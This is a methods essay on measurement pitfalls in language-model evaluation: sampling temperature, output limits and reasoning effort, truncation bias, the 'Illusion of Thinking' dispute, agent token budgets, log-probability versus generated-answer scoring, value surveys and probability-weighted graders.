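Larger models may give more consistent answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, asked models each multiple-choice question ten times and called an answer consistent if at least nine of the ten agreed. At temperature 1, Llama 3 8B Instruct was consistent on 50 percent of questions and Llama 3.3 70B on 94 percent. The questions tested knowledge, so it is still unclear whether refusals become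 equally consistent with size.

The smaller model's average accuracy at temperature 1 had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points between runs, although half of its answers were inconsistent. A stable average therefore doesn't make the labels of single items reliable. This is a problem when a researcher selects requests that a model refused once and then tests whether a treatment makes the model comply. If each request had the refusal item's 33 percent compliance rate, the model would comply with a third of them on the second run without any treatment. Rerunning the selected requests without the treatment shows how often this happens.

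### When the temperature cannot be set

The newest closed models don't let users set the temperature, so some studies mix settings. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026), a safety study of 14 models, used temperature 0 for the models that allowed it and the provider's default for the rest. In such a study, a difference between an open and a closed model may come partly from the temperature.

For a fairer comparison, a researcher can leave the closed model at its default temperature and run the open model at its developer's recommended setting, then rerun the open model at temperature 1 to see whether the conclusion changes. The closed model's default is also what its users get, so it is the right setting for a question about deployment. The money saved by skipping a temperature sweep can pay for more samples per item.

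Repeating an old temperature-0 experiment on a new closed model is harder. The most common of 25 sampled answers is not a substitute for the greedy answer, because the two can differ. In the earlier example, where "No" had 40 percent and three forms of yes had a combined 60 percent, the majority label is compliance even though the greedy reply is a refusal. If the old model is still available, the researcher can rerun it at its default temperature and compare the two models at that setting. If it isn't, the researcher can't separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the temperature, and the paper should report the new rate without claiming a trend.

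## Setting output limits and reasoning effort

On a reasoning model, the output limit, which many APIs call `max_tokens`, covers the reasoning as well as the answer. The reasoning comes first, so a reply can reach the limit before the answer begins.

The refusal item from the first section needs a one-word answer, so a harness written for older models might limit output to 16 tokens. If Claude Fable 5.2 uses all 16 for reasoning, the API returns no text, and the only sign of the problem is the stop reason, which is "max_tokens" in Anthropic's API. If the scoring rule converts everything except "yes" to 0, the harness records the empty response as a refusal.

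Code that worked on one model can run out of tokens on the next. On Fable 5.1, an instruction to answer directly usually kept the model from thinking, so a small output limit was enough. That instruction doesn't work reliably on Fable 5.2, so the same limit can be too small.

Even the largest output limit can be too small. Willison (2026), in *331 posts tagged “claude”*, describes asking each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a code format for images. At the highest effort level, Fable 5.2 spent 128,000 tokens on reasoning, the most that the API allows per request, and returned no image. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 failed in the same way, although Fable 5 and 5.1 had not. Sonnet 5.5's failed attempt cost $1.28, while a good drawing at the next level down cost 6 cents. These are single attempts, but in a study of effort with many such items, ability could appear to fall at the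 highest level only because of the limit.

Retrying until some text arrives creates another bias, because the harness then keeps only the replies with shorter reasoning.

### Effort levels and their defaults

Claude's effort setting has five levels. The default is high on Fable 5.2 and Opus 5 but medium on Opus 5.5. If a script comparing Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.2 leaves the setting out, it runs Opus 5.5 at medium and Fable 5.2 at high without raising an error.

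Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, written before Fable 5.2 came out, describes the levels like this:

| Effort | Thinking |
|---|---|
| low | Minimal; skipped on simple tasks |
| medium | Moderate; sometimes skipped on simple queries |
| high | Almost always; deep on complex tasks |
| xhigh | Always deep, with extended exploration |
| max | Always, with no constraint on depth |

At low and medium effort, the model may skip reasoning on some items, mostly the easy ones. A low-effort run is therefore a poor substitute for a run with reasoning turned off.

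Effort may also change the visible answer as well as the reasoning, because, according to Anthropic, it controls how many tokens Claude spends on a response and trades thoroughness against efficiency. At the higher effort levels in a coding product, Fable 5.2 sometimes started other agents to review its work, which Fable 5.1 did not do on the same tasks. A difference in results between high and max effort may therefore come from this extra review.

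Two models set to the same effort level don't necessarily do the same amount of reasoning. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level, especially at xhigh and max. Researchers can instead compare models at equal token use or equal cost, but these aren't equivalent, because an output token costs twice as much on Fable 5.2 as on Opus 5.5. Whichever they choose, they should set the effort level explicitly and report the average number of output tokens in each condition.

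### Truncated replies are not a random sample

Suppose you run a model on 200 items at high effort. The output limit cuts off 20 replies before they give an answer, and 126 of the other 180 are correct. At low effort, the limit cuts off 4 replies, and 129 of the other 196 are correct.

| Treatment of truncated replies | High effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 126/180 = 70% | 129/196 = 65.8% |
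| Count them as wrong | 126/200 = 63% | 129/200 = 64.5% |
| Assume all would have been correct | 146/200 = 73% | 133/200 = 66.5% |

Dropping the truncated replies gives the right score at high effort only if the model would have answered 14 of the 20 correctly with a higher output limit. It would probably have done worse, because hard items tend to need longer reasoning. If it had answered 6 correctly, the score would have been 66 percent. Without rerunning those items, the researcher knows only that the score lies between 63 and 73 percent. This range is as wide as the share of truncated replies, so adding more items of the same kind doesn't narrow it.

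Counting truncated replies as wrong is correct for the narrower question of how often the model answers correctly within the chosen output limit. A company with a fixed budget may want to know this.

In the table, high effort scores 4.2 points higher if the harness drops truncated replies and 1.5 points lower if it counts them as wrong. The difference could be anywhere from −3.5 to +8.5 points, so we can't tell from these data which setting is better. Asking the model to explain its answer, training it further on long examples or changing the tokenizer can cause the same problem.

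### Grading part of a reply

A limit can also cut off a reply partway through the answer, so the grader sees only a fragment. HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark of harmful requests, fixed the number of tokens to generate because this number affected how often attacks appeared to succeed.

Short output limits are still in use. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) studied whether the grammatical form of a harmful request affects refusal. They capped replies at 300 tokens and counted a reply as complying if a grader found it both compliant and harmful. With this cap, a reply that gave 300 tokens of warnings before the dangerous instructions would count as safe, and one that began to help but later backed out could count as harmful.

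Using the same output limit for every phrasing is fair only if the replies have a similar structure. The worst phrasing added 15 to 71 percentage points, depending on the model, to the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply in ten attempts. The limit alone is unlikely to explain effects that large, but it could affect the exact rates.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

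In June 2025, Apple's paper *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) started a public argument about whether failures on long outputs show a failure of reasoning. The researchers gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens and 25 samples per size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of N disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, and the models had to list every move.

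In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, several models' accuracy fell to almost zero at around eight or nine disks. Near that point, the models also began to use fewer reasoning tokens, although they were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning has a fundamental limit.

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the models had reached their output limit or shortened their answers. Claude Opus wrote most of this reply, and Lawsen later called it a joke full of errors, according to The Decoder. Its main objections can still be checked. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) also attributed the result partly to the design of the experiment in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*.

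At about 10 tokens per move, the list for N disks takes roughly 10 × (2ᴺ − 1) tokens.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |

The limit therefore makes 13 disks impossible. It also rules out 12 if the model writes the whole list once in its reasoning and again in its answer. But it can't explain failures at eight disks. An earlier version of Lawsen's reply assumed that models repeat the full list at every step, which would have put the limit at six or seven disks. In the corrected version, Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit.

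Lawsen then suggested that models stop early by choice. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". A harness that counts such a reply as wrong measures the model's tendency to cut long lists short as well as its ability to write them. Shojaee and colleagues answered that the first wrong move usually comes early, around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight disks. Choosing to shorten the answer would not explain an illegal move at that point. They also removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised paper.

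*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each new request started from the position where the last one ended. The paper ran ten trials per size, and the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and often moved disks back and forth without making progress. Shorter replies did not remove the problem, although one mistake anywhere still failed the whole trial.

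The objection to another puzzle, River Crossing, was stronger. Pairs of people have to cross a river by boat, with restrictions on who may be left together. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the original paper included such cases and counted every answer as a failure. The revised paper leaves them out. Shojaee and colleagues defend their conclusion by noting that the models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

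Not every model of the time failed this way. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well with three pairs in a boat for two and with 100 pairs in a boat for four. It did worst with four and five pairs in a boat for three, so the number of moves is a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as solving the Tower of Hanoi. Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, and they almost always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise estimate. Shojaee and colleagues reply that models have probably seen such programs in training, and that they wanted to test whether a model can carry out the steps itself. When Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt, the models did no better. Writing the program and carrying out its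 steps are different abilities, so a result about one is weak evidence about the other.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation that needs no sudden collapse. In their model, small errors in how the network attends to earlier tokens build up over a long task, and the output goes wrong once the total passes a threshold. Accuracy on a task of length c is

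a = γ(q/2, q / (2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong, Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. If q is 2, the formula reduces to

a = 1 − exp(−1 / (rc²))

With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98 percent at length 50, 63 percent at 100, 22 percent at 200 and 6 percent at 400. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so adding three disks could lower accuracy from 98 to 6 percent without any change in the underlying process.

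Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight kinds of task with three models and 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the data well but failed completely in one case. A version in which errors accumulate more slowly fitted about as well, so the fit doesn't establish the exact mechanism. But the fit does show that a steep drop in accuracy is weak evidence for a separate point at which reasoning breaks down.

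Only the drop at around eight Hanoi disks still holds from the Apple result, and it applies to models from 2025 that had to write out every move without tools. The unsolvable River Crossing cases and the longest Hanoi puzzles do not support the result.

### Token budgets in tests of dangerous capability

Tests of dangerous capabilities often run a model as an agent, and the harness stops it after a set number of tokens, steps or hours. If the budget is one million tokens, a run that would have succeeded after three million counts as a failure, even though an attacker could pay for the extra tokens.

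Suppose an agent makes 50 attempts to break into a test network. It succeeds in 5, gives up in 30 and is still working in 15 when the budget runs out. The success rate within the budget is 10 percent, but it could rise to as much as 40 percent if the unfinished runs continued. A report that gave only the 10 percent figure would omit the most important fact for a safety decision, that 30 percent of the runs had not finished.

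A larger token budget can also allow more attempts. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of success, ten attempts have a 65 percent chance of at least one success. Extra attempts help an attacker most when the attacker can easily tell whether an attempt worked. Evaluators should state both the budget per attempt and the number of attempts, because the same total number of tokens can produce different results depending on how it is divided.

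### Memory limits on the agent's machine

An agent's results also depend on the computer where it runs its commands. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents solve through a command line. Anthropic had noticed that its scores did not match the official leaderboard and that machine failures were stopping as many as 6 percent of tasks. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system shut down a task as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's system let tasks exceed it briefly.

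Anthropic then ran the same Claude model with the same harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no cap.

| Resources | Tasks ended by machine failures | Change in score from strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | — |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | Within noise |
| No cap | 0.5% | +6 points |

Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended amount prevented crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Above three times, the score rose by almost 4 points while machine failures fell by only 1.6. The extra memory let agents use approaches that had not worked before, such as installing large software packages. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a standard set of Python packages, which uses up the memory under a tight cap. Others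 write the mathematics from scratch and succeed, so the cap partly determines which model scores higher.

The bounds in the 200-item example hold only if the limit affects nothing except the replies it visibly cuts off. On Terminal-Bench, removing the cap raised the score by more than the recorded machine failures could explain. A token limit could have a similar hidden effect if the model is told about it and shortens its work to fit.

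The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten samples each. Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate, higher cutoff, and doubting leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups match. In dangerous-capability tests, a small machine can keep a model from showing an ability, just as a small token budget can.

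### Choosing a limit and reporting a budget curve

The maximum output limit that the endpoint supports is a sensible starting point, because a high limit doesn't lengthen replies that end early. Some providers cut replies off below their advertised maximum, so the stop reason and token count are worth saving for every reply. A pilot should include the hardest items, the highest effort level and every condition, because a limit based on the average reply to easy items can be too low for the longest replies.

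If more than about 1 percent of replies in any condition still hit the limit, the researcher can raise it and rerun those items. The rerun should include all samples of each item, not only the truncated ones, so that long replies aren't the only ones resampled. If the limit is already at its maximum, the researcher should report the number of truncated replies in each condition and the lowest and highest possible scores. Lowering the effort level may also remove the truncation, but then the result applies to the lower level.

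For agents, and for any comparison in which the budget could change the conclusion, a curve of success rate against budget is more informative than a single score. The researcher runs each task once with the largest practical budget and records when each run ended and whether it succeeded. Counting the successes up to each smaller budget then gives the whole curve.

| Tokens per run | A: solved | A: still running | B: solved | B: still running |
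|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 40 | 30 | 22 | 65 |
| 300,000 | 46 | 8 | 41 | 38 |
| 1,000,000 | 47 | 1 | 58 | 14 |

Model A solves more tasks than Model B with the smallest budget, but fewer with the largest. A's curve has flattened, and even an unlimited budget could add only one more success to these runs. B has solved 58 tasks and could reach 72 with a larger budget, so a safety evaluator should treat 58 as a lower bound on the number B can solve.

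This shortcut works only if the agent gets no information about its budget. If the prompt or a tool shows how many tokens remain, the agent may plan differently with 100,000 than with a million, so each point on the curve needs its own runs. Each effort level also needs its own curve, with tokens used on the horizontal axis, because readers can't tell from the level's name how much the model reasoned.

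## Scoring by log probability or by generated answer

The researcher has to decide what counts as the model's answer. The harness can extract the answer from a reply the model writes, or it can compare the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer. The two methods often give different results, and so do different ways of comparing the probabilities.

### Formulas for scoring an answer

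The method that needs the least compute lists the options with letters and runs the network once. The harness then picks the letter with the highest probability as the first token of the reply. Dividing each letter's probability by the total for all the letters converts the probabilities to shares, but *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes that this removes the probability the model gives to other tokens. On the refusal item, this division raises "Yes" from 33 to 43 percent, as does dropping full-sentence refusals.

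In other methods, the harness scores the full text of each candidate answer by putting it after the prompt and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. *JET* (2026) computes these probabilities over the whole vocabulary without temperature or truncation, so the sampling settings do not affect them.

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating base models, compares four scores. In the table, P is the probability of the answer after the question, and U is its probability after the word "Answer:" alone. Suppose one answer is a single token of 5 characters, with a P of 0.30 and a U of 0.02. Another has 20 characters and four tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, so its P is 0.24. Its U is 0.001.

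| Score | Formula | One-token answer | Four-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log probabilities | ln P | −1.20 | −1.43 |
| Average per token | ln P / tokens | −1.20 | −0.36 |
| Average per character | ln P / characters | −0.24 | −0.07 |
| Relative to a baseline | ln (P / U) | 2.71 | 5.48 |

Each method selects the answer with the higher score, which is the one-token answer for the sum and the longer answer for the other three. In plain English text, dividing by bytes gives the same result as dividing by characters, but not in scripts where a character takes several bytes.

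Summing token log probabilities penalizes long answers because each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below 1. Averaging per token can overcorrect. A rare name might start with a token of probability 0.01, followed by four tokens of probability 0.99 that complete it. Its average log probability is −0.93, which is higher than the −1.20 of a one-token answer with probability 0.30, although the model is 31 times less likely to write the rare name.

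### Probability split among wordings

A model can also spread the probability of one idea over several wordings. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which is a good answer but not an option. That leaves little for "whirlpool bath", so a common word such as "puddle" can score highest.

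Dividing by U corrects for this, because "whirlpool bath" is an unlikely phrase with or without the question. Holtzman and colleagues tried the scores on GPT-3, and the best one depended on the test. The table gives accuracy in percent for the largest version.

| Test | Sum | Per token | Relative to a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
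| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

A researcher who picks the scoring method after seeing such results can add more than 20 points to a model's accuracy. Gu and colleagues therefore fix one method for each test, using results from 15 base models. They divide by the number of characters on HellaSwag and by the baseline probability on OpenBookQA. They don't divide on BoolQ, where the options are "yes" and "no". Dividing by the number of characters gave some models slightly higher scores on BoolQ, but only because "yes" is one letter longer than "no".

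Scoring the answers without the question helps check whether a model uses the question. On BoolQ, the smallest GPT-3 model that Holtzman and colleagues tested got 58.5 percent right with the question and 62.2 percent without it, so its score was no evidence that it used the question.

Competition between different wordings of the same answer can't always change which option ranks first. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that if the top two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.30, the remaining 0.15 is too small to close the gap, even if all of it belongs to synonyms of the second option. As the title indicates, prompting a model to put more probability on the listed options doesn't reliably make it choose the right one.

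### First tokens that are not answers

Letter scoring avoids the problem of varied wording but assumes the reply starts with its answer. Chat models often start with "Sure" or "I" instead. The harness then compares the small probabilities left for the letters, and the most likely letter may not match the answer the model goes on to write.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often this happened in six chat models. On MMLU, they found these results for four of the models, in percent:

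| Model | Letter differs from written answer | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy of letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |

They also asked 414 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys. The mismatch on these questions was as high as 66.2 percent for Llama 2 7B and fell to 13.3 percent for the 70B model. Refusals caused much of it, because a model that refuses to answer still gives some letter the highest probability. Letter scoring can therefore record a political view for a model that never expresses one. Refusals also caused mismatches on MMLU, where Llama 2 7B refused every question about moral scenarios.

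Showing the model an example of the format made the results of letter scoring more skewed. When the example ended in "Answer: C", C was Llama 2 70B's answer about 85 percent of the time under letter scoring, compared with 32 percent when the model was instead instructed to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly across the letters.

Scoring by the first token can record the wrong answer even when that token is a valid letter. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that starts "A possible answer could be C", which may be scored as A. The paper proposes prefilling the reply with words that make an answer letter the natural next token. This works only on models that still accept prefill.

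A reasoning model generates its first token before the reasoning that produces its answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced replies to start with each of the model's 20 most likely first tokens, then let the model finish. With one base model, 70 percent of replies were correct after the most likely token and 55 percent after the twentieth. Gemma 4 31B, a newer chat model, put nearly all its probability on one token but did almost as well after the others, so its first-token probabilities were poor evidence of whether its answer would be correct.

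Scoring whole sentences can disagree with generation too. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, studied whether six models use the right pronouns for a person. They converted three datasets so that each item could be scored both by comparing sentence probabilities and by checking generated text. The two methods disagreed on 20.2 percent of items. On one dataset, the correlation between them was close to zero for nearly every model and pronoun, and never exceeded 0.18. A model's sentence scores on that dataset therefore barely predicted whom it would misgender when generating text.

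### Three versions of MMLU

In 2023, differences in scoring changed the order of models on Hugging Face's public leaderboard. The leaderboard gave Meta's LLaMA-65B a much lower MMLU score than Meta had published. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to three programs that scored the same questions differently.

The original program compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM, a harness from Stanford, took the token that the model would generate and marked it wrong unless it was the correct letter. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, including both the letter and its text. The table gives the scores in percent.

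| Model | Original | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA-65B beat Falcon-40B by 7 or 8 points in two versions of the MMLU benchmark and lost by 4 in the third. The prompts also differed in small ways, such as EleutherAI's leaving out the line that named the subject, so scoring may not explain all of the difference between versions. Volunteers later changed EleutherAI's program to match the original, and Hugging Face began to rerun its leaderboard. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) published scores from standardized prompts, along with every raw prompt and prediction.

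The two weakest models in the table score close to the 25 percent expected from guessing when they have to pick a letter, but they do better on full answers. Gu and colleagues found a related pattern when they tested one 7-billion-weight model during its training. Its letter scores on MMLU stayed at chance for about the first 400 billion tokens. During that period, its scores were already improving on a "cloze" version, which hides the options and scores each answer's text as a continuation of the question. Strong models, in contrast, score lower on the cloze version. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions, Llama 3 70B scored 93.7 percent with letters and 69.0 percent with the cloze version.

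Scores from the cloze and letter versions of a benchmark have appeared under the same name. One leaderboard used the cloze version of ARC-Challenge and reported 59.4 percent for Llama 2 13B and 60.2 percent for Llama 3 8B, which made the models look nearly equal. Meta used the letter version and reported 67.6 and 78.6 percent.

The OLMES standard calls for running both versions of the test and keeping the higher score. This lets researchers put weak and strong base models in one table, but it makes models of middling ability harder to compare. Two of them may get their scores from different versions, and keeping the higher of two noisy scores slightly favors models that do about equally well on both.

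### Values, preferences and political opinions

Survey questions have no correct answers, so a bad scoring method doesn't show up as low accuracy. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined a popular questionnaire with 62 propositions, four levels of agreement and no neutral option. Of 12 earlier papers that gave it to language models, 10 used prompts meant to force a choice. Without such a prompt, four of the ten models tested in the 2024 study never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model gave one 76 percent of the time. Most of the invalid answers contained arguments for both sides.

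Röttger and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write short pieces, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance on each proposition. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in writing. No proposition changed in the other direction. The format itself therefore probably affects whether models agree, although these results can't establish which format biases the answers. Using the written answers would also have changed the political conclusion, because most of the changes on economic questions were from left to right.

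The stances models express in free text aren't stable either. Changing the kind of piece, for example from a blog post to a podcast, reversed GPT-3.5's stance on 13 propositions and Mistral's on 10. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend testing models in the setting the claim is about, and limiting the claim to that setting.

Newer studies find that the permitted answers matter as much as the scoring method. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked values in abstract questions with the rankings implied by their choices in concrete dilemmas. When both settings forced a choice, Llama 3.1 405B's two rankings had a correlation of about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the abstract questions also allowed "equal preference" and "depends", with those answers left out of the ranking. When the dilemmas allowed them too, the correlation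 fell to zero or below for many models, because few decisive choices remained. A claim that a model acts against its stated values can therefore depend on whether the model was allowed to express no preference.

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) also found that models prioritized values differently in an abstract questionnaire and in concrete conflicts. On average, 7.8 out of ten models shifted in the same direction on a given value. The models generally gave less priority to broad ideals and more to values closer to personal life.

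Researchers disagree about which method is most stable. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers changed less than first-token answers when the prompt was perturbed, and warns against relying on first tokens alone. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared letters, full-answer probabilities and written answers on questions from the World Values Survey. All three varied widely with the prompt. According to *GYROval* (2026), a review of this literature, full-answer probabilities were the most robust of the three. The review also cites one study in which the choices looked close to random after corrections for order and labels, and another in which cultural patterns became stronger without fixed options. Researchers dispute the direction of the effect, so they can't correct a forced-choice score by a known amount.

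A stable score can also be worthless, since a method that gave every option equal probability would always produce the same scores. Shen and colleagues therefore checked whether the measured values predicted how models rated actions in related situations, and found only weak correlations.

Making a model choose a valid option as it generates its answer predicts what people would answer better than reading its first-token probabilities. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) collected 32 million answers from open models that played survey respondents. On three surveys about voting, restricting the output to a short record containing a valid option gave an F1 score, a measure of accuracy that weights all options equally, 0.15 to 0.24 higher than first-token scoring did. For models with 32 to 70 billion weights, the agreement between differently worded versions of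 a question was 0.74 with restricted output and 0.27 with first tokens, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Letting the models write freely and then classifying the text gave 0.76. These results concern imitation of people, so they don't show which method best captures a model's own tendencies.

Forced choice is still useful for large comparisons. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it as consistent and practical at scale, and limits its conclusions to positions on the questionnaire it used. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses multiple choice for direct comparison and open text because it is closer to what users see. If the two formats give different results, reporting both is more informative than averaging them.

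### Small differences and whole replies

Log probabilities work best when the answer is one token and the effect is small. Suppose a change to the prompt raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. Two runs of the network are enough to measure this, whereas sampling needs about 23,500 replies per condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a sampled yes or no as a one-bit version of the underlying probability, which discards most of the information needed to rank items. Log probabilities also suit base models, which may never produce an answer that a script can read.

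Log probabilities are less informative about long replies. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares the average log probability per token of a fixed misaligned reply with that of a fixed aligned one, before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning raises the average for a 100-token misaligned reply from −1.2 to −1.0, the reply becomes almost 500 million times as likely, but its probability is still only about 10⁻⁴³, so sampling will practically never produce it. The increase may reflect a general tendency toward such replies or just a change in vocabulary. The paper states that this measure does not directly estimate misalignment in generated replies, and it also samples free replies.

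### Graders that average over scores

Log probabilities also turn up in experiments that generate their replies, because the grader may use them. Studies of emergent misalignment often ask a grader to rate each reply from 0 to 100 and answer with a number only. Instead of taking the number that the grader writes, the harness averages the possible scores by their probabilities:

score = Σ s × p(s) / Σ p(s)

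Here s runs over the tokens that are valid scores. Suppose the grader assigns a probability of 0.45 to "20", 0.35 to "60", 0.10 to "80" and 0.10 to the first token of a refusal. The weighted average is 38 / 0.9, or about 42, while the most likely score is 20. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) counts a coherent reply as misaligned if it scores below 30, so the reply would be misaligned by its most likely score but not by its average. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) uses a cutoff of 50, so the reply would be misaligned by both scores.

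Averaging a grader's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, keeps information that is lost by taking only the most likely score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that averaging consistently did better, though its advantage shrank when the grader reasoned first, because reasoning concentrated the probability on one score. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that averaging usually helps, but the best range of scores varied with the grader and the dataset, so it is risky to rescale results from a 0–9 grader to compare them with those from a 0–100 grader.

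The formula has several ways to fail:

- **The grader refuses.** If only 5 percent of the probability is on numbers, the formula still returns a score. The code in *Inoculation Prompting* returns no score if the total falls below 25 percent.
- **A score takes several tokens.** "2" may be a complete score or the start of "23". *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) multiplies the probabilities of the digits, and counts "2" as complete only if the reply ends there.
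- **The API returns too few tokens.** Domingues and colleagues rejected GPT-5.x models as graders because they return at most five alternatives, compared with twenty for the previous generation. If the only token returned is a refusal, the harness can't tell whether a usable score lies behind it. *Prompt framing* excludes cases where valid answers make up less than 90 percent of the probability from analyses that need the full distribution.
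- **The probabilities change between calls.** In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), the same query gave a score of 3 a probability of 90 percent once and 82 percent another time, with the rest on 4. The averages were 3.10 and 3.18.

### Replacing log probabilities with samples

When an interface doesn't return log probabilities, as with the GPT-6 models whenever they reason, a researcher can estimate an answer's probability by sampling many replies and counting how often it appears. If 33 of 100 replies are yes, the estimated probability of yes is 33 percent. The table gives the number of replies needed for a standard error of one tenth of the probability.

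| Probability of the answer | Replies needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100 |
| 10% | 900 |
| 1% | 9,900 |
| 0.01% | About 1,000,000 |

The samples have to be drawn at temperature 1 without truncation, or at whatever setting the claim is about. Shen and colleagues note that five samples at temperature 0.7 have an 81 percent chance of missing an option whose probability is 10 percent. At temperature 1, the chance would be 59 percent. If there are two options, the lower temperature cuts the rarer one's probability from 10 percent to about 4 percent.

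Far fewer samples are enough for ranking many items or averaging over them. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) estimated an open model's token probabilities by sampling. Its estimates correlated with the actual probabilities at 0.71 with one sample per prompt, 0.85 with four and 0.92 with sixteen. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025) used the probabilities of "yes" to predict a model's performance, and a limited number of samples worked about as well as the true probabilities.

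Sampled ratings can replace the weighted average in the same way. In the example above, the scores have a standard deviation of 23 points excluding refusals, so averaging about 21 ratings of one reply reduces the standard error to 5 points, and averaging 132 reduces it to 2. With a single rating per reply, the average over many replies is still unbiased, but the share of replies below a cutoff is biased. For instance, the example reply averages 42, but half of its single ratings would fall below 30.

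Losing log probabilities is a smaller disadvantage for reasoning models than it appears from the table. The probability of "Yes" after the reasoning depends on what the model has just written, and is often close to 0 or 1. Suppose half of the reasoning texts lead to a probability of 98 percent and half to 2 percent. The overall probability is 50 percent, and a researcher has to sample many reasoning texts to estimate it. Using the final token's probability instead of the sampled answer would reduce the variance of that estimate by only 8 percent.

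Asking the model to state its probabilities takes less compute, and Ahnert and colleagues found that it gave the closest match to the distribution of human answers within groups. But the stated probabilities don't estimate how often the model itself would give each answer, since a model can state "30 percent yes" and then answer no every time.

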